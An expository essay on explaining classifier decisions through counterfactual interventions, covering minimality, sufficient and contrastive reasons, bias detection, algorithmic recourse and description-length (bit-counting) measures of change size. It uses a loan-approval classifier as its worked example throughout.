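# Explaining classifier outputs by short interventions: counterfactual changes, description length and how explanations are tested

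## Classifiers, interventions and code lengths

A classifier is a function that takes a description of something and returns a label for it. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are systems that accept or refuse loan applications. Many classifiers are now neural networks with millions of internal variables, and an applicant who was refused a loan would learn very little from a list of them. Another way to explain an output is to name a change that would have altered it. For example, a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explanations of this form for automated decisions in Europe, where scholars disagreed about whether EU data protection law gave people a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued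 that such an explanation can help someone understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and that a company can provide it without disclosing how its system works.

Finding a change to the input that changes a classifier's output is not enough to explain that output. For example, replacing every entry on a rejected loan application with the entries of someone who got a loan changes the output, but it doesn't show why the original application was rejected. Methods in this field therefore also penalize larger changes, and the most general way to measure the size of a change is to count the bits needed to describe it.

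### A loan classifier

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) uses the standard setup, with a finite list of features, such as employment or income band, that each have at least two possible values. An input x gives every feature exactly one value. A classifier f assigns each possible input a label f(x) from a list of at least two.

A small example from Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, will serve throughout. A loan classifier accepts an applicant who is employed AND (male OR owns property), and refuses everyone else. One applicant is employed, female and without property. The condition in brackets fails for her, so the classifier refuses her. (In the original she also rents in the city centre, which never affects the decision.)

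This classifier returns only a decision, whereas many trained classifiers first compute a number, the score, and then turn it into a decision. In the two-label setting of *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), the score lies between −1 and 1 and the decision is its sign. With more labels, there is usually a score or a probability for each. A change to the input can therefore move the score a long way without changing the decision. For example, an applicant whose score rises from −0.9 to −0.1 is still refused.

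A *local* explanation accounts for a single output, such as the classifier's refusal of this applicant, while a *global* explanation accounts for the classifier's behaviour across all inputs. For a local explanation of the label given to an input x, Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, take a set of features and measure the probability that a random input that agrees with x on those features gets the same label. For a global explanation, they average that probability over all inputs x.

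The loan classifier gives an example, with employment as the only feature in the set and all eight combinations of employment, gender and ownership assumed equally common. The classifier refuses only one of the four kinds of employed applicant, so employment scores 1/4 as an explanation of this applicant's refusal. The average score over all applicants is 13/16, largely because the classifier always refuses unemployed applicants. Employment therefore summarises the classifier fairly well, even though it explains her refusal poorly. *Why this and not that?* (2025), a logical study of contrastive explanation, gives an example of a complete global explanation for classifiers with yes-or-no features, which is a formula equivalent to the whole classifier. That formula is short for the loan classifier but would be long for a large neural network.

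### Changing the input

An intervention i is an instruction to set some variables to new values and leave the rest alone. Applying i to an input x gives the changed input i(x). Liu and Lorini point out that research on explainable AI often calls an intervention a "perturbation".

The idea that interventions explain comes from philosophy. Older accounts of explanation had difficulty capturing why the height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) uses the philosopher James Woodward's answer, on which X helps explain Y if, under suitable background conditions, some intervention on X changes the distribution of Y. Making the pole taller lengthens the shadow, but lengthening the shadow by tilting the ground does not change the pole's height.

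Liu and Lorini observe that a classifier seen only from outside has two layers, inputs and output, so many of the usual puzzles about causation, such as telling it from correlation, do not arise. These puzzles can return when an intervention sets an intermediate variable inside a neural network.

The intervention edits the application form, not the applicant's life. Someone who changes career may find that their income changes too, but an intervention on the career entry leaves the income entry alone. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the classifier returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Such a statement can be true whatever the causal relations in the world are. Where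 realism matters, they suggest changing income and career together.

The changed input x′ = i(x) is the *counterfactual*. It did not occur, but we consider what output the classifier would have produced for it. The loan applicant has three yes-or-no features, so there are only seven possible interventions, few enough to list.

| Features changed | Changed input | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | employed, female, no property | refuse |
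| gender | employed, male, no property | accept |
| ownership | employed, female, owner | accept |
| employment | unemployed, female, no property | refuse |
| gender, ownership | employed, male, owner | accept |
| employment, gender | unemployed, male, no property | refuse |
| employment, ownership | unemployed, female, owner | refuse |
| all three | unemployed, male, owner | refuse |

Changing either gender or ownership alone reverses the refusal. Changing both also reverses it, but one of the two edits is unnecessary. Günther and colleagues call any input with a different label a *weak* counterfactual and the closest such input a *strong* counterfactual. If distance is the number of features changed, all three changed inputs are weak counterfactuals, but only the two with a single change are strong. An intervention is *minimal* if it has no unnecessary edits. A counterpart to the minimal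 intervention is the *sufficient reason*, a minimal set of feature values that fixes the output whatever the other features are.

The two single changes tie by this count, but the applicant can use them very differently. She may be able to buy property. The fact that changing her gender reverses the decision gives her grounds to complain of bias.

### Counting in bits

Counting changed features works for a form with three yes-or-no entries, but it gives no sensible way to compare raising an income by £15,000 with turning the background of a photograph green. Both changes can be measured by the number of bits needed to describe them.

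A code assigns each possible message a string of 0s and 1s, its codeword. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* works only with *prefix codes*, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If three messages a, b and c have the codewords 0, 10 and 11, a receiver can split 01011 into 0, 10 and 11 without commas. If c had the codeword 01 instead, 010 could mean either "a, b" or "c, a".

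A prefix code can have only a limited number of short codewords. A codeword of length L takes up a share 2^−L of a total of 1, and the Kraft inequality says that the shares cannot add up to more than that total. In the code above, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so a fourth message can be added only by lengthening an existing codeword. Codes correspond to probabilities because probabilities also divide up a total of 1. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) review this correspondence in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* before applying it to neural networks. For any probability distribution, there is a prefix code that gives a message of probability P a codeword of −log₂ P bits, rounded up to a whole number.

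An event of probability 1/2 therefore takes 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. An event of probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one of probability 1/1000 takes just under 10, because ten doublings make 1,024. If messages arrive with the probabilities the code assumes, no other prefix code has a shorter average length.

Sender and receiver have to agree on the code before the message exists. Once a message is known, anyone can devise a code that gives it the one-bit codeword 1, so its short length is meaningless. Grünwald shows that with a code fixed in advance, the chance of shortening a random run of coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. The code for interventions also has to be fixed in advance, or anyone could make their preferred explanation one bit long.

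Code lengths of this kind depend on a choice of probabilities. *Kolmogorov complexity* depends instead on a choice of programming language. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. A one-line loop can print a string of 10,000 bits that consists of 0001 repeated 2,500 times. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program will almost certainly have to contain the whole sequence. The two measures can differ greatly. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, a paper in mathematical psychology, gives the example of a string of a million 1s, which takes a million bits in the code suited to a fair coin, although a very short program can print it.

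The essay *Occam's Razor*, on the site Read the Sequences, argues for measuring description length with programs rather than ordinary sentences. An English word can be short because the listener already knows what it stands for. "Thor threw the lightning" is a short sentence, but a program that simulated an angry god would be much longer than one that simulates Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. Interventions have the same problem, since an instruction as short as "Make her look older" changes most of the pixels in a photograph of a face.

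Grünwald describes two practical drawbacks of Kolmogorov complexity. First, no program can find the shortest program for every string. Second, switching between general-purpose languages changes a string's complexity by up to a constant. The constant doesn't depend on the string, but it can dominate the complexity of a short one. A change to a loan form is a very short string, so the choice of language can determine which intervention has the shortest description. Practical methods use more restricted languages, in which a computer can find the shortest description.

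### The two-part code

The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle uses code length to choose between hypotheses. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020), a survey, traces it to Jorma Rissanen's 1978 paper "Modeling by shortest data description". A hypothetical sender transmits data D in two steps. She first sends a hypothesis H, using L(H) bits, and then sends D in a code based on H, using L(D|H) bits. MDL selects the hypothesis with the smallest total, L(H) + L(D|H). If H assigns probabilities to the data, L(D|H) is −log₂ P(D|H), so a better fit shortens the second part of the message.

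Suppose a sender encodes 100 coin tosses, 20 of them heads, using one of two hypotheses. The first is that the coin is fair, which takes 1 bit to state. The second is that the coin lands heads 20% of the time, which takes 8 bits to state, 1 for "biased" and 7 for the percentage. Under the first hypothesis, each toss takes 1 bit to encode. Under the second, a head takes 2.32 bits and a tail only 0.32, so the 100 tosses take about 72 bits.

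| Data | Fair coin | Coin with 20% heads |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tosses, 20 heads | 1 + 100 = 101 bits | 8 + 72 = 80 bits |
| 10 tosses, 2 heads | 1 + 10 = 11 bits | 8 + 7 = 15 bits |

With 100 tosses, the biased-coin hypothesis gives a much shorter total description. With ten tosses and the same share of heads, it saves fewer bits on the data than the seven extra bits needed to state it. Read the Sequences gives the extreme case of a coin that shows the sequence htthht. The hypothesis that someone fixed the coin to show exactly this sequence makes the data 64 times more probable than a fair coin does. That saves six bits, but writing the sequence into the hypothesis takes six bits, so the total is no shorter. Each extra bit of hypothesis has to at least double the probability of the data to avoid lengthening the total.

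The weak point is L(H), the length of the hypothesis. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, which could make the choice between hypotheses arbitrary. Yang and colleagues add that for neural networks, the sender must also decide how precisely to state each parameter, which changes the trade-off between L(H) and the length of the data given H. Later versions of MDL avoid the problem by encoding the data without stating a particular hypothesis, but an explanation cannot avoid it this way because it has to be stated to someone.

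Current machine learning has rougher forms of the same trade-off. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to explain how one observation turns into another by composing a program out of learned operations. The training procedure multiplies the error remaining after k steps by λ^k, where λ > 1, and keeps the program length with the smallest product. An extra step therefore lowers the product only if it cuts the error by more than a factor of λ.

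Explanation by intervention involves a similar trade-off. An intervention i replaces the hypothesis, and its description length L(i) is the number of bits needed to state it in a fixed code. A change in the classifier's output replaces the better fit to the data. The aim is to change the output as much as possible while keeping L(i) as small as possible. Both terms in Rissanen's sum are measured in bits, but a change in output, such as a rise in a loan score, is not, so someone has to decide how many bits it is worth.

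## When a change of input counts as an explanation

Comparing changes of input by length is useful only if such a change can explain an output. The argument that it can is that explaining an outcome means saying why it happened rather than something else. A good explanation names what the outcome depended on, which we can find by changing one thing and checking whether the outcome changes too. If part of a change makes no difference to the outcome, the outcome did not depend on it, so a good explanation leaves it out.

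### Why this rather than that

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. "Why did the bank refuse her?" combines "why" with a yes-or-no question, "Did the bank refuse her?", and the speaker assumes the answer is yes. Miller argues that the why-question also contains a comparison, often unstated.

Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes two comparisons a speaker can have in mind. Someone may ask why the bank refused an applicant rather than accepting her. Acceptance is then the *foil*, an alternative that could not have happened alongside the refusal. Or they may ask why the bank refused her when it accepted someone else, in which case the other person's acceptance is the *surrogate*.

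In a question about a surrogate, the second applicant largely determines the answer. If that applicant was an employed man without property, the two forms differ only in gender, so gender explains the difference. If that applicant was an employed woman who owned a flat, ownership explains it. A question about a foil has no second applicant, so anyone who answers it with a counterfactual has to invent one. Several invented applicants may work equally well but give different answers.

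### What an outcome depends on

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the circumstances. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) repeats a well-known counterexample. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, and John Jones takes them, so it follows that he avoids pregnancy. The deduction is valid, but the pills don't explain why he avoids pregnancy, because he would have avoided it without them.

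Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) analysed statements about what would have happened in terms of possible worlds. On their view, "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds when B is true in the worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single closest world, while Lewis allowed ties. Liu and Lorini apply Lewis's version to classifiers by treating each possible input as a world and measuring its closeness by how many feature values it shares with the actual input. "If she had been male, the bank would have accepted her" is true because the closest input with a male applicant is an employed man without property, whom the classifier accepts. "If she had been male or unemployed, the bank would have accepted her" is false because two inputs tie for closest and the classifier refuses one of them, the unemployed woman.

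Woodward's theory adds conditions on the change itself. An ideal intervention on X sets X regardless of its usual causes. It affects Y only through X, and it doesn't alter how Y depends on its other causes. Editing an entry on a loan form meets these conditions. The new entry replaces the old one, whatever produced it, the form is the classifier's only input, and the other entries stay the same. Anyone who can run the classifier can therefore find out what its output depends on by editing the form and rerunning the classifier.

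Changing a single input can fail to reveal a cause when another input is enough to keep the output the same. Suppose the same bank accepts an employed man who owns property. Changing only his gender does not reverse the decision, because he still owns property, and changing only his ownership does not reverse it, because he is still male. Yet both facts have something to do with his acceptance. Under the theory of actual causes that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2005, a fact can count as a cause if changing it would make a difference under altered circumstances. The man's gender can therefore count as a cause, because it would have decided the matter if he had owned no property.

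### Changes without idle parts

Closest-world semantics allows a true counterfactual to include unnecessary changes. For example, "If she had been male and had owned property, the bank would have accepted her" is true even if either change alone would have been enough. Mentioning both is a milder version of the mistake of citing John Jones's birth control pills to explain why he didn't become pregnant. A separate definition must therefore require every listed change to be necessary.

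Bertossi (2020), in *An ASP-Based Approach to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, calls an intervention *counterfactual* if the classifier returns the other label after it, and defines two ways for such an intervention to be minimal:

- A counterfactual intervention is minimal by inclusion if no other counterfactual intervention changes only some of the same features.
- It is minimal by number if no other counterfactual intervention changes fewer features.

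Every intervention that is minimal by number is also minimal by inclusion, but an intervention can be minimal by inclusion without being minimal by number. The bank would refuse the employed male owner if he were unemployed, which takes one change. It would also refuse him if he were female and owned no property, which takes two. Neither of those two changes alone would lead to a refusal, so both interventions are minimal by inclusion, but only unemployment is minimal by number.

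Bertossi turns this into a score for each feature value, called its *responsibility*. The score is one divided by the size of the smallest inclusion-minimal change that includes the feature, or zero if there is no such change. For this man, employment scores 1, and gender and ownership each score 1/2. For the woman the bank refused, gender and ownership each score 1 and employment scores 0. The idea comes from Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's work on degrees of responsibility, as Bertossi (2020) notes in *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*.

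Minimality by number gives shorter explanations, but it can leave out something important. For example, an explanation of the man's acceptance that mentions only his job is correct but omits that the bank's rule refers to gender. Minimality by inclusion keeps every feature that can contribute to a reversal, but produces more explanations to read.

### What fixes an output and what can alter it

A *sufficient reason* for an output is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees it. The sufficient reason for the woman's refusal is that she is female and owns no property, since the classifier refuses every such applicant, employed or not. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the output. Her refusal has two, {gender} and {ownership}.

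Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that either kind of explanation determines the other through minimal hitting sets. A *hitting set* shares at least one member with every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any member would make it miss one of those sets. The only minimal hitting set of {gender} and {ownership} is {gender, ownership}, the pair of features in her sufficient reason.

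| Applicant | Decision | Contrastive explanations | Features in sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| employed, female, no property | refuse | {gender}, {ownership} | {gender, ownership} |
| employed, male, owner | accept | {employment}, {gender, ownership} | {employment, gender}, {employment, ownership} |

This duality holds because the sets of features that guarantee the output when fixed are the same sets that hit every contrastive explanation. If fixing a set guarantees the output, any change that alters the output must change at least one feature in the set, so the set hits every contrastive explanation. Conversely, if a set hits every contrastive explanation, a change that leaves the whole set alone cannot contain one. Such a change cannot alter the output, so fixing the set guarantees the output. The minimal guaranteeing sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets.

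The same reasoning works in the other direction, because a change alters the output only if it disrupts every set of features that guarantees it. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) gives an example with three rules where feature 3 alone fixes the output, as do features 1 and 2 together. Any change that alters the output must include feature 3 and either feature 1 or feature 2, so the contrastive explanations are {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

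Ignatiev and colleagues derived the result from Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosis in the 1980s. The entries on the woman's form contradict the false claim that the classifier accepts her. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of entries that contradicts this claim, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of entries whose removal would end the contradiction. Existing algorithms for analysing contradictory formulas could therefore find both kinds of explanation.

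It follows that a feature appears in some sufficient reason if and only if it appears in some contrastive explanation, which *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states as a separate result. The two methods identify the same relevant features and differ only in how they group them. Employment appears in neither kind of explanation for the woman's refusal, but all three features appear in both kinds for the man's acceptance.

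The duality also helps to detect bias. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, discuss a classifier that admits an applicant called Luna to an academic programme. Luna grew up in a wealthy town and has applied once already. She also has a job history, strong grades and a pass in the entrance exam. There are four sufficient reasons for her admission:

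- exam, grades and hometown
- exam, work experience and hometown
- exam, earlier application and hometown
- grades, work experience and hometown

Her hometown is in all four, so changing it removes every guarantee. The classifier would have rejected her if she had come from a poorer town, whatever her other merits. Darwiche and Ji call contrastive explanations *necessary reasons*, and the name fits this example well.

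### Whether one counterfactual is enough

White and d'Avila Garcez object that a counterfactual on its own explains little. In their example, a bank's system declines Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, but would have accepted him at $35,000. He can't tell from this whether the system ignores income below $35,000 or gives him credit for each extra dollar. He also can't tell whether $34,000 would be enough if he enrolled on an MBA. A counterfactual omits the relative importance of the causes, the form of their effects and how they interact. They argue that nobody in physics would accept a list of such statements in place of the governing equation.

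They base the objection on Woodward's definition of a causal explanation, which requires both the actual value of the cause and a generalisation that relates changes in the cause to changes in the effect. Their method, CLEAR, fits an equation to the classifier's behaviour near the input and reports counterfactuals alongside it. In one case, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's marital status to married raised the network's probability to 0.57, while CLEAR's equation predicted 0.61.

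The best reply is that a counterfactual already contains a small generalisation. "With the rest of her form unchanged, the classifier accepts her if she is male and refuses her if she is female" covers both values of gender. An equation could add nothing about how the decision on this form depends on gender alone. The statement also meets Woodward's minimum standard, since it is true and at least one intervention confirms it. It leaves out what happens when other entries change as well, for example that being male would not help her if she were unemployed. More counterfactuals can supply this information, and a list of the decisions on all eight possible forms would describe the loan classifier completely.

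The reply works less well for income, because we can infer little about a curve's shape from two points. But an equation takes longer to state than a counterfactual, and CLEAR's equation was wrong by 0.04 in the example, whereas the classifier itself produced the figure of 0.57. White and d'Avila Garcez accept that a faithful equation may be too complicated for many users, and that a bank customer may only want to know which features had the most impact. Their objection refutes the claim that one counterfactual describes how a classifier behaves around an input, but not the weaker claim that one counterfactual can answer one why-question.

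### Changes that cause other changes

In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) study what happens when changing one part of an applicant's life also changes others, as a new career can change an income. In their example, a bank adds an applicant's salary to five times her bank balance and grants a loan if the total reaches $225,000. An applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank has a total of $200,000. If only one of these figures changes, she needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

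Suppose that applicants save 30% of their salary. A raise of $10,000 then also adds $3,000 to her balance. Her new total is $85,000 plus five times $28,000, which is exactly $225,000. In the edited form, the raise was $25,000, two and a half times what she needs.

Ignoring side effects can also make advice look better than it is. Karimi and colleagues imagine a team that wants to grow more rice and learns that a model predicts a higher yield at a higher altitude. But moving the field 100 metres uphill might also lower the temperature by about 1°C, and the predicted yield might then not improve. They prove that making the suggested changes in the real world is guaranteed to produce the edited input only if no other feature depends causally on the changed ones.

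Their alternative is to search over actions instead of edits. For each possible action, a causal model predicts the applicant's whole new form, and the classifier then judges that form. The method selects the successful action that requires the least effort. They tested it on 50 people in German credit data whom the classifiers had rated as risky. Actions taken directly from edited forms required on average 39% more effort than the causal recommendations for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the edited form implied waiting six years, while the causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. These figures depend on how they measured the effort of each change and on causal equations estimated by linear regression. In practice, people rarely know the true causal model.

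This is a strong objection to using edited forms as advice, but a weaker one to using them as explanations. The bank's formula uses two numbers, regardless of how the applicant came by them. The bank would have approved her at $100,000 with the same balance, and this tells her something about the formula. Karimi and colleagues suggest calling such statements "contrastive" rather than "counterfactual", which would make the difference clearer. Their example also shows that the size of a change depends on whether we count the applicant's actions or the changes to her form. Getting a raise is one action, but it makes two changes to the form.

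### When two changes are equally small

Changing either the woman's sex or her property ownership would reverse the bank's refusal. Each change alters one feature, is minimal by inclusion and has a responsibility of 1, and Lewis's semantics treats both resulting inputs as closest. None of these measures favours advising her to buy property over supporting her complaint of bias, or the reverse.

Liu and Lorini call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender or race, can alter it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when it has a contrastive explanation made up entirely of protected features. The explanation {gender} therefore proves that the decision in her case is biased, which {ownership} does not show.

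Breaking the tie in favour of useful advice would hide this proof. Karimi and colleagues describe how methods for giving advice often forbid changes to gender or age, because nobody should be advised to change them. A bank that used such a method could tell every employed woman without property that buying a home would get her a loan. Each explanation would be true, minimal and possible to act on, but none would reveal that the bank doesn't require the same of men, so an auditor also needs the changes that the advice leaves out. Unless someone has specified what an explanation is for, the safest course is to report all the tied changes.

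### Five kinds of counterfactual

In February 2026, Amgoud and Cooper studied which properties a method for producing counterfactuals can have at the same time. They state nine properties as axioms and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. One impossible combination consists of three requirements that each seem reasonable:

- The method always returns at least one explanation.
- The explanation contains only values that the input does not already have.
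- Every input with those values gets a different label from the original.

The loan classifier shows why these conflict. The woman lacks the values "unemployed", "male" and "owner". None of them guarantees acceptance, alone or in combination, because the classifier refuses even an unemployed male owner. "Employed" and "male" together would guarantee acceptance, but "employed" is a value she already has.

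The axioms separate five kinds of counterfactual. Amgoud and Cooper use "sufficient reason" for values that are enough to *avoid* a decision, which differs from the sense used above. The last column of the table gives the smallest examples for the woman's refusal.

| Kind | What it guarantees | Her refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Every input that lacks these values gets another label | none |
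| Local necessary reason | Replacing these values on her form, in any way, changes the label | female; no property |
| Global sufficient reason | Every input with these values gets another label | employed and male; employed and owner |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | The same, using only values she lacks | none |
| Credulous sufficient reason | Putting these values on her form changes the label | male; owner |

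Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including those that look for the closest input with another label, produce the last and weakest kind. They also prove that any method that always returns an answer, uses only new values and changes the label is equivalent to ranking the possible changes and returning the top ones. Closeness is one such ranking, whereas in closest-world semantics it is part of what a counterfactual means. Even their version of a Lewisian method accepts every label-changing input within a chosen distance, not only the closest.

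Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons suit people best because one short statement can cover many changes. In their example, a classifier recommends the beach on hot days. "If it had not been hot" covers both mild and freezing weather, while a method that lists new values has to include each separately. When features have more than two values, as here, a contrastive explanation guarantees only that some new value would work and does not identify it. But necessary reasons do not always exist. The same classifier recommends the cinema on a freezing day for a friend who likes reading, and no part of that input is a necessary reason. The case for necessary reasons also rests on general research about people's preference for short explanations, as Amgoud and Cooper did not test the five kinds of explanation on users.

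### Counterfactuals with a guarantee

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, start from closest-world semantics and then relax it. A full closest-world explanation lists every input that has a different label and is as close as possible to the original. For the woman this list is short ("male or owner"), but for larger classifiers it can be very long. They tried to compute such lists for 3,755 predictions by tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. In 428 cases the computation did not finish within five minutes. Among the rest, the median list had 19 inputs and the longest had 17,697.

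Their replacement, the *conjunctive counterfactual*, consists of the features to change, one changed input as a witness, and the features that must keep their old values, which they call the support. The new label is guaranteed whatever values the other features take. For example, if the woman had been male and still employed, the bank would have accepted her with or without property. The guarantee holds only while she has a job, because the classifier rejects unemployed men.

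They prove that the smallest sets of features to change are exactly the contrastive explanations. They also prove that for any contrastive explanation and any witness, some sufficient reason for the witness's label includes all the changed features. This gives a simple procedure:

1. Find a contrastive explanation and a witness. Here these are {gender} and an employed man without property.
2. Find a sufficient reason for the witness's label that includes the changed features. He is employed and male, which is enough for acceptance.
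3. Remove the changed features. What remains, employment, is the support.

The procedure needs no measure of distance, and its results can differ from those of closest-world semantics. For the employed male owner, the closest input that the bank refuses is an unemployed male owner, so a closest-world explanation mentions only his job. Another explanation is the conjunctive counterfactual that the bank would have refused him if he had been female and without property, employed or not. This explanation changes two features, and both changes are needed.

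Conjunctive counterfactuals were much quicker to compute than complete lists, with a median of half a second for the tree ensembles, and every computation finished. Their guarantees were broader for the tree ensembles, where 58% of features were free on average, than for small neural networks, where only 17% were. For the networks, the guarantee covered nothing beyond the witness itself in 22% of cases. Choosing the witness more carefully reduced this to 12%. The guarantee also made the explanations longer. The average explanation changed about two features for both types of classifier, but stating it with its support took about 10 features for the tree ensembles and 23 for the networks.

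## Measuring the size of a change: distance, number of features and bits

An intervention is minimal if no smaller one would change the classifier's output, so the definition needs a measure of size. Bertossi leaves the measure open and accepts any partial order on interventions. Most methods use a distance between the original input x and the changed input x′, while others count changed features or bits. Which change is smallest often depends on the measure used.

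### Counts and distances

Counting the changed features works well for text. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that labels "I loved the movie" positive and "I hated the movie" negative, where the sentences differ by one word. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) also counts features, but it only considers removing them and looks for the smallest set whose removal changes the label.

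Counting the changed features ignores how far each one moves, so a pay rise of £1 and one of £1 million count as equally large changes. The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes, and the squared L2 distance adds up their squares. For yes-or-no features, the L1 distance is an edit distance, as *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) notes, so for the loan classifier it equals the number of features changed.

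Numerical features also need a common scale. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that the scales of different features rarely correspond in any meaningful way. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD), which is the median distance of the recorded values from their own median. If five applicants are aged 20, 30, 35, 50 and 100, the median is 35, the distances from it are 15, 5, 0, 15 and 65, and the MAD is 15. A change of 30 years then has size 2. One very old applicant barely affects the scale. The whole distance is

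d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k, summed over all features k.

They tried three distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score. For each student, they looked for the closest input for which the network predicted an average grade. The table gives the results for three white students, with GPA first and exam score second.

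| Original values | L2, unscaled | L2, scaled by standard deviation | L1, scaled by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

GPAs vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so without scaling, even an impossible change in GPA counts as small. Scaling the L2 distance fixes this, but the resulting counterfactuals still change both GPA and exam score, while those found with scaled L1 change only the exam score. For both Black students in the sample, the counterfactuals found with all three distances changed race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

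Categories such as occupation cause a further problem, because no scaling of the numbers determines how much a change of category should count. *EMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) applies an L2 penalty to changes in numbers and a fixed penalty to each changed category. On simple datasets, it got good results by weighting numbers about a tenth as much as categories, a ratio found by trial. Measuring both kinds of change in bits would give them a common unit.

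### The cost of changing k features

Suppose a form has n features with v possible values each, and an intervention changes k of them. A sender can describe the intervention in three steps:

1. State k. It can be any whole number from 0 to n, so a code that treats these as equally likely takes log₂(n + 1) bits.
2. State which features change. There are C(n,k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) ways to choose k features from n, so this takes log₂ C(n,k) bits.
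3. State the new values. Each changed feature has v − 1 values to choose from, so this takes k log₂(v − 1) bits.

The total is

L(i) = log₂(n + 1) + log₂ C(n,k) + k log₂(v − 1).

With 100 features of 16 values each, describing one change takes 17.2 bits, two take 26.7 and three take 35.7. Each extra change adds about nine bits, so for small changes to these features, counting bits and counting features give the same ranking. The rankings can differ when some features have many more possible values than others, because a new postcode, for example, takes more bits to describe than a new answer to a yes-or-no question.

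They also differ for the loan form. Its three features are yes-or-no, so once the receiver knows which features change, the new values need no extra bits. Changing gender alone takes 2 + log₂ 3 ≈ 3.6 bits, as does changing both gender and ownership. Changing all three features takes only 2 bits, because there is only one way to choose all three.

This oddity disappears if the sender and receiver instead choose a code by assuming that each feature changes independently with probability 1/10. A changed feature then takes 3.3 bits to encode and an unchanged one 0.15 bits, so describing one change to the loan form takes 3.6 bits, two changes take 6.8 and three take 10. Both codes are legitimate, but only this one gives longer descriptions when more features of the loan form change.

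### L1 and L2 as code lengths

Code lengths and probabilities are interchangeable up to rounding (*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, 2026), so we can ask which distribution over changes each distance implies.

Let δ be the change in one numerical feature, recorded to a precision of ε. A *Laplace distribution* has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. With scale b, it gives the change a probability of about (ε/2b) e^(−|δ|/b). The code length is minus the base-2 logarithm of this, or

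log₂(2b/ε) + |δ|/(b ln 2) bits.

The first term is the same for every change, so it does not affect the ranking. The second term is an L1 penalty. Half of all draws from a Laplace distribution fall within b ln 2 of its centre, so b ln 2 is its median absolute deviation (MAD). If we choose b so that b ln 2 equals the feature's MAD, the second term becomes |δ|/MAD. Wachter and colleagues' distance is then a number of bits, and each MAD of change adds exactly one bit. They mention the Laplace distribution as a sensible model of errors in the data held about a person.

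A Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, gives the change a probability of about (ε/σ√(2π)) e^(−δ²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. The code length is

log₂(σ√(2π)/ε) + δ²/(2σ² ln 2) bits,

which is a constant plus a squared L2 penalty. A change of one standard deviation costs 0.72 bits and a change of ten costs 72. Spreading the same total over ten features, with one standard deviation each, costs only 7.2 bits. Squared L2 therefore makes many small changes cheap.

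Minimizing L1 distance tends to produce explanations that mention few features. Suppose a loan score rises by 3 points for each unit of feature A and by 4 points for each unit of feature B, and an applicant needs 25 more points. The smallest change under L2 raises A by 3 and B by 4, which gains 9 + 16 points. The smallest change under L1 raises only B, by 6.25, because B adds more points per unit. The L1 size of this change is 6.25, compared with 7 for the change to both features.

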